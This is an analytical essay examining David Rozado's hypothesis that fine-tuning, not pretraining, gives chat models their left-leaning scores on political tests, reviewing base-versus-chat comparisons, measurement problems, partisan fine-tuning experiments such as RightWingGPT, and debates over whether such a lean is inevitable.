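# David Rozado's claim that fine-tuning, not pretraining, gives language models their political leanings

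## What does Rozado claim about the source of political leanings?

Large language models are programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. The ones inside chatbots such as ChatGPT tend to give answers that standard political questionnaires score as left of centre. David Rozado, a researcher at Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand, began measuring this shortly after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In 2024 he also reported that the raw models from which companies build chatbots scored close to the centre on the same questionnaires.

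In February 2024, Rozado offered the hypothesis that a chatbot's politics come from fine-tuning, the later and much smaller part of its training. He described the evidence as inconclusive in July, and by October he was also reporting a mild left lean in models that had not been fine-tuned. In the popular, stronger version of his claim, fine-tuning is the source of a chatbot's politics and the web text used earlier in training contributes little or nothing.

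### From base model to chat model

A single question, "Should the government raise the minimum wage?", is enough to show what each stage of training does.

Developers first produce a base model through pretraining. They train it on a large amount of text, mostly from the web, adjusting its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Given the wage question, a base model continues the document and does not reliably answer. It might produce an economist's column, a second exam question or an argument in a comment section. Any political lean at this stage would be in the probabilities the model assigns to possible continuations. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) suggests that such a lean could arise because the model may be more likely to generate phrases associated with the most common viewpoints in its training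 text.

Post-training is everything after pretraining, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect example prompts with good responses and train the base model further on them. The model now answers the wage question in the style of the examples, perhaps with a paragraph for, a paragraph against and a closing judgement. Which side that judgement favours may depend on the examples, even if none of them concerned wages.

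Many models then go through preference training. The model produces two answers to the wage question, one focusing on the workers who would earn more and the other on the jobs that might disappear. A rater, human or AI, picks the better answer, and further training makes answers of that kind more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a second model to predict the raters' choices, then use its scores to train the first. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the second model and trains directly on the rated pairs. A slight preference for one kind of answer, repeated over many thousands of judgements, could noticeably shift a model's political leanings even if no rater intended it.

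Developers post-train a base model to produce a chat model, which Rozado calls a "conversational LLM". Comparing the two models' answers to the same questions is the obvious way to find out what post-training did.

For most of his comparisons, Rozado used political orientation tests, which are questionnaires that turn a person's answers on topics such as taxes, abortion and policing into a position on one or more scales. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* used two of these tests on chatbots and called them an imperfect proxy. It reports that the Political Compass Test has 62 items and two scales, one economic and one social, while the Pew Research Center's typology quiz has 16 questions and a single scale. The people who write a test decide what it asks and where its centre lies, so "left lean" is shorthand for where a model's answers fall on that test's scale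 and implies nothing about belief or intent.

### How Rozado's position changed

Rozado at first considered pretraining data a possible source of ChatGPT's left lean. In March 2023 the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, published his first policy brief on ChatGPT, *Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023), which discusses three possible sources. The first is web text. He expected news organisations, universities and social media platforms to feature prominently in the training data, and most professionals in those institutions lean left. The second is the human raters, who might have been biased themselves or worked from biased instructions, and the third is the developers' design decisions. He did not rank the three, though he explained web text most fully.

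Eleven months later, Rozado (2024) published *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, the study that made the base-model result known. He gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chat models and to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. The chat models mostly scored left of centre, while the base models did not. In the abstract he called it an "intriguing hypothesis" that political preferences get into models "mostly post-pretraining", and said his evidence for it was preliminary. His second reason for the hypothesis was that he could fine-tune a model on a modest amount of partisan text to score left or right as he chose, which showed at least that supervised fine-tuning can produce political leanings.

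Rozado found the result surprising because the web is unlikely to be politically balanced, and one would expect a base model to repeat whatever it had seen most of. He tentatively explained it by analogy with languages. English dominates the training data, yet models become proficient in languages they have seen far less of, so a model may also be able to learn the whole range of political opinion from an uneven sample. I think the analogy explains how a model could voice a rare opinion, but not why it would do so as often as it voices a common one. A base model left to run on its own, for example, will still write far more English than Welsh.

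In the February text, Rozado already asked readers to treat base models' scores with caution, because these models often replied to test questions with incoherent or contradictory text. He also raised the possibility that pretraining might create a left lean that shows only once the model has learned to answer questions, even if the fine-tuning is politically neutral. He wrote that his evidence did not support this explanation but could not rule it out. Another possibility was that other developers had trained their models on text generated by ChatGPT, and the models had picked up its lean that way. He doubted that this could explain every model in the sample, and it would not explain ChatGPT's own lean.

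Rozado revised the preprint in June 2024, and the journal PLOS ONE published the study in July. By then he had compared the software that sorted the base models' replies with human raters and found only modest agreement. The journal version of *The political preferences of LLMs* is therefore more guarded. In it, Rozado called the base-model results "suggestive but ultimately inconclusive" and wrote that he could not determine whether the lean stems from pretraining or from fine-tuning. He dropped the language analogy. In February he had found no support for the rival account, but he now held that the evidence could neither support nor reject it. He also added that a test-taker can land in the centre either by holding moderate views throughout or by giving answers on both sides that cancel out, and he thought the base models were doing the latter.

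Some of the stronger reading comes from Rozado himself. His newsletter post *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, which summarizes the study for general readers, refers to the "critical role of SFT" in imprinting political preferences. The post also repeats that the base-model results are inconclusive, but a hurried reader could easily miss that caveat.

The Institute for Cultural Evolution, a think tank, funded the 2024 study. Its co-founder Steve McIntosh took part in discussions about the data for the fine-tuned models, according to Scimex's *Who would AI vote for?*, and the institute's own writings were used to fine-tune one of them. This involvement is a reason to treat the fine-tuning half of the study with some care. It matters less for the base-model scores, where the problem is that the models gave incoherent answers.

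In October 2024 the Centre for Policy Studies, a British think tank, published Rozado's *The Politics of AI*. He dropped the questionnaires and asked models to write at length about European policy, parties and leaders. Base models' policy recommendations were now "mildly left of center", he wrote in his summary, *An Analysis of AI Political Preferences from a European Perspective*. He warned again that the base models' incoherence added noise.

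The Manhattan Institute report of January 2025 did the same for the United States with four methods. Base models leaned slightly left on three of them, which examined partisan vocabulary, policy proposals and the tone of remarks about politicians, but again scored near the centre on the fourth, a set of orientation tests. Rozado concluded that the pretraining data probably contain a lean, and he discussed the later stages under the heading "Amplification". He left the origin of the base models' lean open. Wikipedia, journalism and academic papers may tilt left, but judging by the models whose data are public, they make up a small part of the pretraining data. He also allowed that post-training might be perfectly neutral, and that the lean might only appear to grow because base models are hard to measure. A March 2025 preprint of *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* keeps these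 passages almost word for word.

In both versions of the 2024 study, and again in 2025, Rozado denied that his results show companies deliberately putting politics into their models. He thought it more likely that this happens by accident, when raters follow the norms of their culture or guess at what their employer wants, and the model extends the pattern to political questions that no rater saw. His experiments record what models write, so they cannot show what companies intended.

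### How the claim reached the public

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, brought Rozado's charts to a much larger readership in March 2024 with an essay in The New York Times, when only the preprint existed. The blogger Kevin Drum later presented the charts in Jabberwocking's *Commercial chatbots lean to the left* without the warning about incoherent answers. He called the base models "pretty centrist" and described them as untrained, though they have been through the largest stage of training. Readers who think base models are untrained will naturally assume that a chatbot's makers added any politics it has afterwards. Drum himself, however, guessed that the lean came from a mixture of Silicon Valley culture, a written culture that leans a little left, and explicit training against racist or hateful output.

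Coverage of the journal version was often more careful. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's chatbot Grok leans much further to the left* mentioned the incoherent answers, the possibility that a pretraining lean surfaces only after fine-tuning, and the denial of deliberate bias. RealClearWire's *Every Leading Large Language Model Leans Left Politically* (2024) also quoted the denial. The Daily Signal, in a very similar article, told its conservative readers that Rozado could not say conclusively whether the data or the fine-tuning was responsible. Liberty Nation's *Who's to Blame for Widespread Political Bias in AI?* presented the popular version as a question, asking whether models learn partisan answers only in the later training.

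### Create, amplify or reveal

Post-training might create a political lean in a base model that had almost none, amplify a weaker lean left by pretraining, or only reveal a lean that was already there at full strength, by making the model coherent enough for a questionnaire to register it. In February 2024, Rozado's hypothesis was close to the first possibility, though he qualified it with "mostly". His 2025 report favours the second, and he has consistently left the third open.

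Random answers can make it hard to tell whether fine-tuning amplifies a political lean or only reveals it. Suppose a base model leans four points to the left but answers half the questions at random, and the random answers average zero. It will score two points left. If nine in ten answers are random, it will score 0.4 points left, which would look centrist. Fine-tuning that only stopped the random answers would then appear to produce a four-point lean. If fine-tuning only reveals the lean, the gap between a base model and its fine-tuned version should close as researchers find better ways to measure the base model. If fine-tuning amplifies the lean, some of the gap should remain however good the measurement. If fine-tuning creates the lean, the base model should score near the centre even under methods that don't depend on its answering questions.

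The accounts also differ on how much the pretraining text matters. If fine-tuning amplifies or reveals a left lean, the model must have picked up that lean from its pretraining text, whether or not the text itself leans left. Changing the political mix of that text should then change the chat model. If fine-tuning creates the lean, the change should have little effect, and the places to look for the source are the SFT examples and the raters' choices.

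Fine-tuning a model on material with no political content, such as recipes and arithmetic, would help separate the three accounts of where its political lean comes from. A lean that appeared after this training would look like one that pretraining had put there. If fine-tuning creates the lean, the model should stay near the centre. If fine-tuning amplifies a small lean from pretraining, that lean should become visible but stay small until slanted examples or raters enlarge it. One complication, which Rozado's remarks about cultural norms bring out, is that a polite, careful, considerate style of answer may itself have political associations in the pretraining text, so examples that never mention politics could still move a model's politics. Partisan fine-tuning, such as Rozado used to make RightWingGPT, is a weaker test because all three accounts are consistent with a model moving after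 enough of it.

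## Do models lean left only after fine-tuning?

Researchers who compare base models with chat models have repeatedly found that the chat models lean further left. It is much harder to show that the base models have no political lean, because a model that ignores the question also tends to score near the centre.

### The 2024 comparison

Between December 2023 and January 2024, Rozado gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chat models, ten times each, for a total of 2,640 tests. His scripts asked each question in a fresh conversation so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. The prompt listed the permitted answers and ended with a neutral phrase such as "I select the answer:" to nudge the model into choosing one. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo then matched the reply to a permitted answer. If it found no match, the script asked again, up to ten times.

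The Political Compass Test has an economic and a social scale, each running from −10 to 10, with the left and libertarian ends negative. The chat models averaged −3.69 on the economic scale and −4.19 on the social one. They also scored left of centre on most of the other tests, but the Nolan Test classed most of them as centrist. Rozado left this discrepancy for further research.

He then tested the five base models and, for comparison, a fake model that answered at random. On the Political Compass and three similar tests, the base models scored very close to the centre, and he could hardly distinguish most of them from the fake one.

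That makes the result harder to interpret, because random answers also fall in the centre. A base model that scores there could be politically balanced or could be answering at random. The samples are also uneven. Rozado compared five base models from two families with 24 chat models from a wide range of developers, and he did not test the base models behind most of those chat models.

### How random answers hide a lean

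The software found no permitted answer in 42% of the base models' replies, compared with 11% of the chat models'. Rozado's scripts discarded these replies and tried again, making up to ten attempts per question. If every attempt failed 42% of the time, all ten would fail for only about one question in 6,000. Nearly every question therefore got an accepted answer, and the base models' scores are only as reliable as those answers.

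The software probably didn't classify the base models' replies very well. When Rozado read a sample of 110 of them himself, he and the software agreed on which answer the reply gave only 56% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.41. For a sample of 119 chat-model replies, the two agreed 93% of the time and kappa was 0.91.

If a share q of the accepted answers is random and averages zero, a true lean of L produces a score of (1 − q)L. If a base model has a lean of −4, about as large as the chat models', and q is 0.8, it will score −0.8, which looks like the centre on a scale from −10 to 10. Repeating the test ten times does not correct this, because averaging reduces the scatter but leaves the factor of (1 − q) in place.

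The 0.8 is an illustrative assumption. It is also a different quantity from the 42%, which is the share of replies left out of the score. A model with no lean would score zero whatever the value of q, so the calculation shows only that a hidden lean is possible.

Answers can also be uninformative without being random. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), the base version of OLMo, an open model, answered "no" to all 1,222 questions. Such a model's score depends entirely on the wording of the questions. If "no" is the left-wing answer to half of them, the model will score in the exact centre.

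The base version of Llama 70B had a subtler problem in the same study, in that it barely distinguished one question from another. Its probability of answering "yes" averaged 55%, with a standard deviation of 9 points across questions. The chat version's standard deviation was 41 points, which means that it usually gave something close to a firm yes or no.

### The spinning arrow

Some researchers doubt that political orientation tests are a valid way to examine language models, because the results depend on how the questions are asked. Röttger and colleagues showed in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) that changing the wording around a question changes a model's answers, and with them its position on the Political Compass. They also found that models respond differently when they have to pick an option than when they can write freely.

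Rozado replied that the direction of the lean stays the same. He had varied the opening and closing phrases each time a model retook a test, and the median variation in a model's score was still only 8.03%. The direction was also the same for most models and most tests, which is good evidence that the chat models' lean is more than chance.

The 8.03% is weaker evidence than it seems. It is a coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, and some of the tests run from 0 to 100 with their centre at 50. Rozado's tests have 36 questions on average. Someone who answered a 36-question test on that scale by tossing a coin would average 50 with a standard deviation of about 8, which gives a coefficient of about 17%. The median for the base models was 18.26%, close to the coin-tossing figure, and the median for the chat models was 6.7%. By this rough measure, the chat models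 answered consistently, but the base models may not have.

Rozado conceded more on forced choice, accepting that making a model choose from a fixed list is an artificial constraint. He recommended that future studies look at long, open-ended answers.

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested the claim more rigorously in *Only a Little to the Left*. They took 89 statements from the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey. They used each statement in its original wording, in a paraphrase and in a version with the politics reversed, and introduced it in ten different ways. Eleven models responded three times to every combination, for a total of 88,110 responses. Under nine of the ten introductions, the models wrote freely, and the researchers used a classifier they had trained on hand-labelled examples to determine whether each response agreed with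 the statement. The reversed versions guard against a tendency to agree, because a model that agrees with every statement also agrees with its reversal and scores near zero.

The sample included base and chat versions of Falcon, Llama and Mistral models. The base models all scored around zero overall, and post-training moved the models significantly to the left in all three families. The chat models stayed on the left whichever introduction the researchers used, but the base models did not. The smaller Llama 2 base model, for example, came out moderately left after "Give your opinion on the provided statement" and far to the right after "Please respond to the provided statement".

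The measured political leanings of chat models are therefore fairly stable, while those of base models vary widely. An average near zero can hide large swings to the left and right, and Faulborn and colleagues warn that prompting may not be the best way to examine base models.

GPT-4 also scored close to the centre in this study, so post-training does not always leave a model with a clear left lean. A chat model may score near the centre because it declines to take sides. In Rozado's 2024 tests, 33% of GPT-4's replies contained no permitted answer, mostly because the model declined to choose on the grounds that it had no political preferences.

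### Free text from base models

Rozado followed his own advice about open-ended answers in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*. He had 20 chat models and six base models write policy recommendations on 27 topics and comments on 290 public figures, then analysed the text in several ways.

To compare vocabulary, Rozado collected 1,000 two-word phrases that Democrats in Congress use much more than Republicans do, such as "gun violence", and 1,000 that Republicans favour, such as "southern border". He then measured which party's usage each model's text resembled more. When he applied this method to a million news articles, the results correlated at 0.80 with outside ratings of the outlets' bias. He also had gpt-4o-mini label the models' policy recommendations as left, centrist or right, and their comments on public figures as positive, neutral or negative. Finally, he gave the models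 three political orientation tests. This time he began the base models' prompts with a few neutral questions and answers to show them what to do, a technique called few-shot prompting.

Even with these examples, the base models showed no left lean on the tests, though they did on every other method. Every base model's combined score was less biased than any chat model's. Rozado suspected that incoherent answers had obscured the test results, and the random-answer calculation makes that plausible. Base models are better at continuing text than at filling in questionnaires, so their free text should contain less noise than their test answers.

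The mild lean has other possible explanations. Rozado pointed out that phrases Democrats favour, such as "health insurance", may be more common in everyday English, in which case a base model writing ordinary prose would look slightly Democratic. A reader commenting on his European analysis raised a similar problem with the policy recommendations. Text that begins "We recommend that EU leaders" mostly comes from NGOs, academics and opinion pages, and few libertarians write it. A base model continues the kind of document it is given, so the prompt itself may lead it to write in a left-leaning genre.

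In that European analysis, Rozado also measured how favourably models wrote about parties and ideologies, from −1 for negative to +1 for positive.

| Subject | Chat models: left | Chat models: right | Gap | Base models: left | Base models: right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political parties | +0.71 | +0.15 | 0.56 | +0.09 | −0.04 | 0.13 |
| Mainstream ideologies | +0.79 | +0.24 | 0.55 | +0.21 | −0.06 | 0.27 |
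| Extreme ideologies | +0.06 | −0.77 | 0.83 | −0.18 | −0.46 | 0.28 |

The base models favoured the left in every row, but their lean was only a quarter to a half the size of the chat models'. Noise alone could explain the difference if between half and three-quarters of the base models' text carried no political signal. Post-training could also have strengthened a lean that was small to begin with. The figures fit either explanation, but they are evidence against the idea that base models have no lean.

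### Matched pairs on voter surveys and foreign affairs

The cleanest comparison is to ask a base model and the chat model made from it the same questions. Both have the same pretraining, so any difference between them must come from post-training or from how researchers measure it.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025, since revised) compared three such pairs on policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 American voters. Each model answered every question ten times, five with "Support" listed first and five with "Oppose" first, and the researchers kept its most frequent answer. They then placed the models on the same left-right scale as the voters, where strong Democrats in the 2022 survey averaged −3.06.

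*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found that most of the scores of the base models it tested were near the political centre, even though open training datasets contain about three left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which scored −1.73 on the 2022 questions, between weak and strong Democrats. After post-training, all three models scored around −2.75 on those questions, close to strong Democrats.

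| Model | Shift to the left, 2022 survey | Shift to the left, 2024 survey | Conservative answers, base (2022) | Conservative answers, chat (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 | 3.0 | 46% | 20% |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 37% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 | 1.6 | 26% | 17% |

This is probably the best evidence for Rozado's original hypothesis. The three base models gave the same answer under both orderings more than 85% of the time, so they were not simply guessing. Using the most frequent answer also gives a weak preference as much weight as a strong one, so the shift cannot come merely from chat models being more decisive. Post-training changed Qwen's preferred answer on at least a quarter of the questions. Llama already leaned left, so post-training is better described as amplifying its leaning than creating it.

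The researchers excluded the base version of Mistral Nemo because swapping the order of the options showed that it always picked the first one. The swap would not detect a model that answers "Support" to nearly everything, which remains a weakness.

Aldahoul and colleagues also report that post-training made the models' positions more coherent, but this adds little. They measure coherence by coding each answer as +1 or −1 and taking the variance, which is always 4p(1 − p) for a share p of conservative answers. Any model that moves from 46% conservative answers to 20% will therefore look more coherent.

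They regard their main result as consistent with two earlier papers that linked RLHF to changes in models' political stances: *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* by Santurkar and colleagues (2023) and *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* by Perez and colleagues (2022). Both papers appeared before Rozado's base-model study.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, examined seven matched pairs from seven developers in the United States, France and China, but asked about countries instead of parties. In one scenario, a military aircraft strays into another country's airspace and that country shoots it down. The model has to say which country acted more justifiably, A or B. The researchers also swapped the countries and asked which had acted less justifiably, so that a habit of picking A would cancel out. They read the model's probabilities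 for "A" and "B" directly, so they did not need software to interpret the replies.

The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 on favourability to China, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), where zero is neutral. That score was not significantly different from zero. The chat version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Six of the seven pairs moved in the direction one would guess from the developer's home country. All three Western models moved away from China, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it. Six out of seven could still be luck (p = 0.125), and Qwen was the only model that ended up clearly favouring China.

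Forced choice also seems to have exaggerated the effect. When Bladon and Bent let Qwen's chat version explain its reasoning before answering, its score fell to +0.84, and it picked China about as often as the other country.

This study supports Rozado's hypothesis only by analogy, because favouring China is neither a left-wing nor a right-wing position. If its result holds, post-training can give a model a political preference that its base model does not show. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that the base models may have biases that the questions fail to bring out, and that post-training may only have made the models sensitive to the questions. One base model, Zhipu's GLM 4, had a clear preference against China (−1.47), though they suspect that its developer had already trained it on some instruction data. For Qwen, they favour the view that post-training created the preference. Its base version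 handled the answer format, putting 99.8% of its probability on "A" and "B", but showed no significant preference.

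## What do the fine-tuning experiments show?

Rozado's second reason for suspecting post-training was that he could change a model's politics by fine-tuning it. In 2023 and 2024 he fine-tuned four models on political text he had chosen, and each ended up with roughly the political lean he intended. This is good evidence that supervised fine-tuning can give a model a political lean, but much weaker evidence that ordinary fine-tuning gave ChatGPT and its competitors theirs.

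### RightWingGPT and its successors

Rozado announced the first model, RightWingGPT, in February 2023. He started from davinci, a model in OpenAI's GPT-3 family, and aimed to give it political views roughly opposite to ChatGPT's. The blog post *RightWingGPT* quotes him describing the politics he wanted, including Christian morality, low taxes, free markets, a strong military and a willingness to give up some civil liberties for protection from crime and terrorism.

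Rozado started with 354 right-leaning answers to questions from 11 political orientation tests, plus several hundred longer answers to political questions. He selected these by hand, drawing partly on writers such as Thomas Sowell and Milton Friedman. He then had another OpenAI model reword them and ended up with 5,282 pairs of prompts and answers, according to the part of his announcement that appears in the forum thread *The Crazy Years*. The computing cost less than $300, including trial runs.

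RightWingGPT consistently scored right of centre on tests that Rozado had not used in training. But political tests cover many of the same issues, so a model that has learned right-wing answers about abortion and taxes from one test will probably give similar answers on another. Rozado also let a few people talk to the model in a private demonstration, and they all agreed that it leaned right. This is some evidence that its lean extended to conversation, although he chose the participants and they presumably knew what the model was for.

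For the 2024 study, Rozado fine-tuned three more models from gpt-3.5-turbo, a chat model. He trained each for two epochs, or two passes through its training text.

| Model | Snippets of text | Tokens | Human-written sources | Position on the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeftWingGPT | 34,434 | 7.6 million | *The Atlantic*, *The New Yorker*, books by authors such as Bill McKibben and Joseph Stiglitz | Left |
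| RightWingGPT | 31,848 | 6.8 million | *National Review*, *The American Conservative*, books by authors such as Roger Scruton and Thomas Sowell | Right |
| DepolarizingGPT | 14,293 | 17.1 million | Institute for Cultural Evolution, Steve McIntosh's *Developmental Politics* | Near the centre |

Rozado supplemented all three collections with gpt-3.5-turbo's answers to political questions, written from the desired point of view. LeftWingGPT was fine-tuned on 7.6 million tokens, roughly the length of sixty novels, which is very little for training a language model. He thought DepolarizingGPT scored near the centre because it gave moderate answers throughout.

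*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* tested LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT again. Both leaned the intended way on all four of Rozado's measures, and their combined scores were further from the centre than any other model's. The one oddity was that LeftWingGPT strongly favoured Democratic phrases, while RightWingGPT favoured Republican ones only slightly. Rozado noted that Democratic phrases may be more common. It may also matter that gpt-3.5-turbo already leaned left, so fine-tuning had to shift RightWingGPT further.

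### What can cause a lean and what did

Rozado trained his models on thousands of partisan articles and answers because he wanted partisan models. A company making a general-purpose assistant chooses examples that teach it tasks such as fixing a spreadsheet or explaining a medical result. Rozado's results explain ChatGPT's leanings only if ordinary post-training contains something that affects models as LeftWingGPT's data did, only more weakly. That may well be true, but his experiments don't test it. In the journal article, he was careful to claim only a "potential role" for supervised fine-tuning.

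The 2024 experiment is also limited by its starting model, gpt-3.5-turbo, which had already been through post-training and leaned left. LeftWingGPT therefore shows that more fine-tuning can strengthen an existing lean, and RightWingGPT shows that later training can override one, wherever it came from. Neither shows what fine-tuning does to a model with no lean. The 2023 experiment may come closer because davinci was probably a base model, but Rozado placed it in the later GPT-3.5 family in his brief and in GPT-3 in his announcement.

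Rozado also did not fine-tune a comparison model on a similar amount of non-political text. This hardly matters for RightWingGPT, since such text is unlikely to have moved gpt-3.5-turbo to the right. It matters more for DepolarizingGPT, because fine-tuning on almost any text might have brought the original model closer to the centre.

Researchers had already produced the same kind of evidence for pretraining. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-wing, centrist or right-wing text from news sites or Reddit. RoBERTa fills in blanks, so they gave it statements from the Political Compass Test followed by "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "disagree". Left-wing text generally moved the models left and right-wing text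 moved them right. The largest shift came from left-wing Reddit posts, which took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03.

Most of the other shifts were small. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news text changed it by 0.64, on a scale from −10 to 10. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push the model to the extremes either. Rozado's models shifted more readily, but this does not show that fine-tuning is the stronger influence. His models were much newer, and their training data included direct answers to political questions, which are very similar to test answers.

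The two experiments are also more alike than the names of their training stages suggest. Much of LeftWingGPT's training text came from magazine articles, and Feng and colleagues used news articles. Both experiments added concentrated partisan text at the end of training. Neither shows what happens when political text is spread thinly throughout pretraining, as it is for a real base model.

### How a lean could arise by accident

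Suppose a company tells its raters to mark down answers that demean a group of people. A rater then compares two answers about immigration. The first discusses pressure on wages and housing, and the second discusses what migrants contribute. Neither demeans anyone, but a rater who is unsure what the employer wants may pick the second to be safe. If many raters do this, the model will learn a political preference that appears nowhere in the company's instructions. Rozado has this sort of process in mind when he writes about cultural norms and raters' guesses, but he has no experiment on raters to support it.

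Models may also learn to avoid ordinary conservative opinions when they are trained to avoid bigotry. If racist posts often appear online next to praise for mainstream right-wing politicians, training a model against racism could also make it less likely to praise those politicians. This would require both stages, since the model would learn the association in pretraining and post-training would then discourage both kinds of statement.

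Differences between models from the same company also suggest that their political leanings are unintentional. *How Chatbots became Political* reports that when Rozado tested three Meta models, one came out as "Establishment Liberal" and another as "Ambivalent Right". A company deliberately steering its models would probably have given them more consistent leanings.

Fine-tuning on non-political examples can change a model's political answers, but not always in the expected direction. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, fine-tuned two copies of a Qwen chat model on about a hundred examples each, all asking for the model's favourite sports team. One copy learned to name teams from coastal American states and the other teams from the South. Terry expected the coastal copy to become more liberal and the Southern copy more conservative,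 and registered nine questions in advance, each asking for a rating from 0 to 9.

Both copies changed in much the same way. They became more supportive of gun rights, usually a conservative position, and of abortion, usually a liberal one. The original model had rated its support for gay marriage at 9 with near certainty, but both copies sometimes rated theirs at 1. When Terry asked them to explain their more radical answers, they often contradicted themselves or wrote nonsense, such as "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection".

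Terry suggests that the models may just have learned to express opinions, which the original usually denied having, or that the training may have damaged them and made their new answers mostly noise. The design may also have been a poor test of regional associations. Florida and the Carolinas are both coastal and Southern, so the two lists of teams may have overlapped. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that teaching a model to give opinions through fine-tuning always moves it left.

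An experiment on writing style found a clearer effect. The experimenter took 848 excerpts from an essay on evolution by the Victorian naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace and had gpt-4o-mini rewrite them in the style of Donald Trump's tweets. A model rated almost all of the rewritten excerpts politically neutral, and more of the rest left-wing than right-wing. The experimenter then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4.1 on the rewritten excerpts, the originals, and an even mixture. The model trained on the Trump-style text became significantly more authoritarian on the Political Compass Test, and the mixture had a smaller effect in the same direction.

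The experimenter suggested that this might help to explain chatbots' politics. If the careful, considerate style that raters reward is more common among left-leaning writers, a model could pick up their opinions along with their style. The evidence for this idea is indirect. Trump's style belongs to one very famous politician, while a polite assistant could resemble a librarian, a customer service agent or a civil servant, and it is not obvious how such people vote. A model trained to be helpful might just as well avoid politics and go along with whatever the user believes. The obvious next experiment is to rewrite the same essay in the style of a chatbot and see whether the model moves left.

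Rozado doubted that training on ChatGPT's answers could explain why every other model leans left, and his experiments show another limit to that explanation. Some of RightWingGPT's training data came from gpt-3.5-turbo, so a left-leaning model can evidently produce right-leaning examples when asked. It is more likely to pass on its own lean when a developer collects its ordinary answers without considering politics.

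### Is a left lean inevitable?

Rozado concludes from his fine-tuned models that the left lean of AI systems is "not inevitable". Hagendorff (2025) argues nearly the opposite in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*. Many developers train their models to be helpful, harmless and honest, and Hagendorff maintains that a model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left.

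He argues that harmlessness is a moral aim, not a neutral technical one. In practice it means avoiding hate speech, exclusion and unfair treatment, which are especially prominent concerns on the left. Conservatives also tend to value loyalty, authority and sanctity, which developers' guidelines barely cover. On honesty, he argues that a truthful model will follow the scientific consensus on matters such as climate change and vaccines, and that people who reject this consensus are more often on the far right. He cites a 2024 study by Fulay and colleagues in which training models to be more truthful increased their left lean.

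RightWingGPT shows that a developer can make a right-leaning model, but it does not refute this argument, because Hagendorff claims that nobody can make one that is also harmless and honest. Rozado did not test his models for either quality. Hagendorff's account also explains why chat models from many different companies lean the same way, which Rozado found noteworthy. If the companies all train for similar virtues, their models could lean the same way even if the companies have no shared political aim.

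But "must" is too strong. Many questions on political tests have no factual answer for an honest model to report, and avoiding harm does not settle them. Someone worried about harm could support a higher minimum wage because it would help low-paid workers or oppose it because it might eliminate jobs. A model could also describe both concerns and leave the choice to the user. Hagendorff allows that developers might approximate neutrality, but he thinks real neutrality would mean indifference to harm. This is plausible for a question about whether to persecute a minority, but much less plausible for one about the top rate of income tax.

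Hagendorff also takes it as established that post-training introduces the lean. He cites Rozado's 2024 study for this, although Rozado had called its base-model results inconclusive. It seems reasonable to argue more modestly that the usual aims of post-training may tilt a model to the left unless its developer takes care to prevent it, and that the size of the tilt will depend on how the developer interprets "harm".

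### How much commercial chatbots differ

In June 2026 The Washington Post asked six chatbots about 30 political questions each and recorded whether they gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek's V4 Pro in 70%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and xAI's Grok 4.3 in 40%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 7% and presented both sides in the other 93%.

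If Google also trains Gemini for harmlessness and honesty, Gemini's result counts against the strict version of Hagendorff's claim. The result for Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing platform Gab advertises as conservative, suggests that political steering isn't easy. Half of Arya's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, twelve times as many as contained only right-leaning ones. Rozado made a right-leaning model for $300, but he didn't have to turn it into a product that was good at everything else.

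But the Post's percentages depend heavily on its instructions. It told the models to answer in no more than 30 words and at the level of a 14- or 15-year-old, which leaves little room for a second point of view. A critic reran the test on two models and removed these constraints step by step. In the last step, the critic also dropped questions on which few Democrats hold the supposed left-wing view or few Republicans hold the supposed right-wing view, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources.

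| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No special instructions | 34% | 9% |
| No special instructions or fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

Some left lean remained after the one-sided answers disappeared. Under a stricter scoring method, which measured whether an answer favoured one side even while presenting both, 73% of GPT-5.5's answers in the last condition still leaned at least slightly left, compared with 30% of Claude's. Other AI models did this scoring, so the scores may also be biased. The Post's method would count a model as balanced if it always mentioned both sides, even if it always recommended the left-wing policy.

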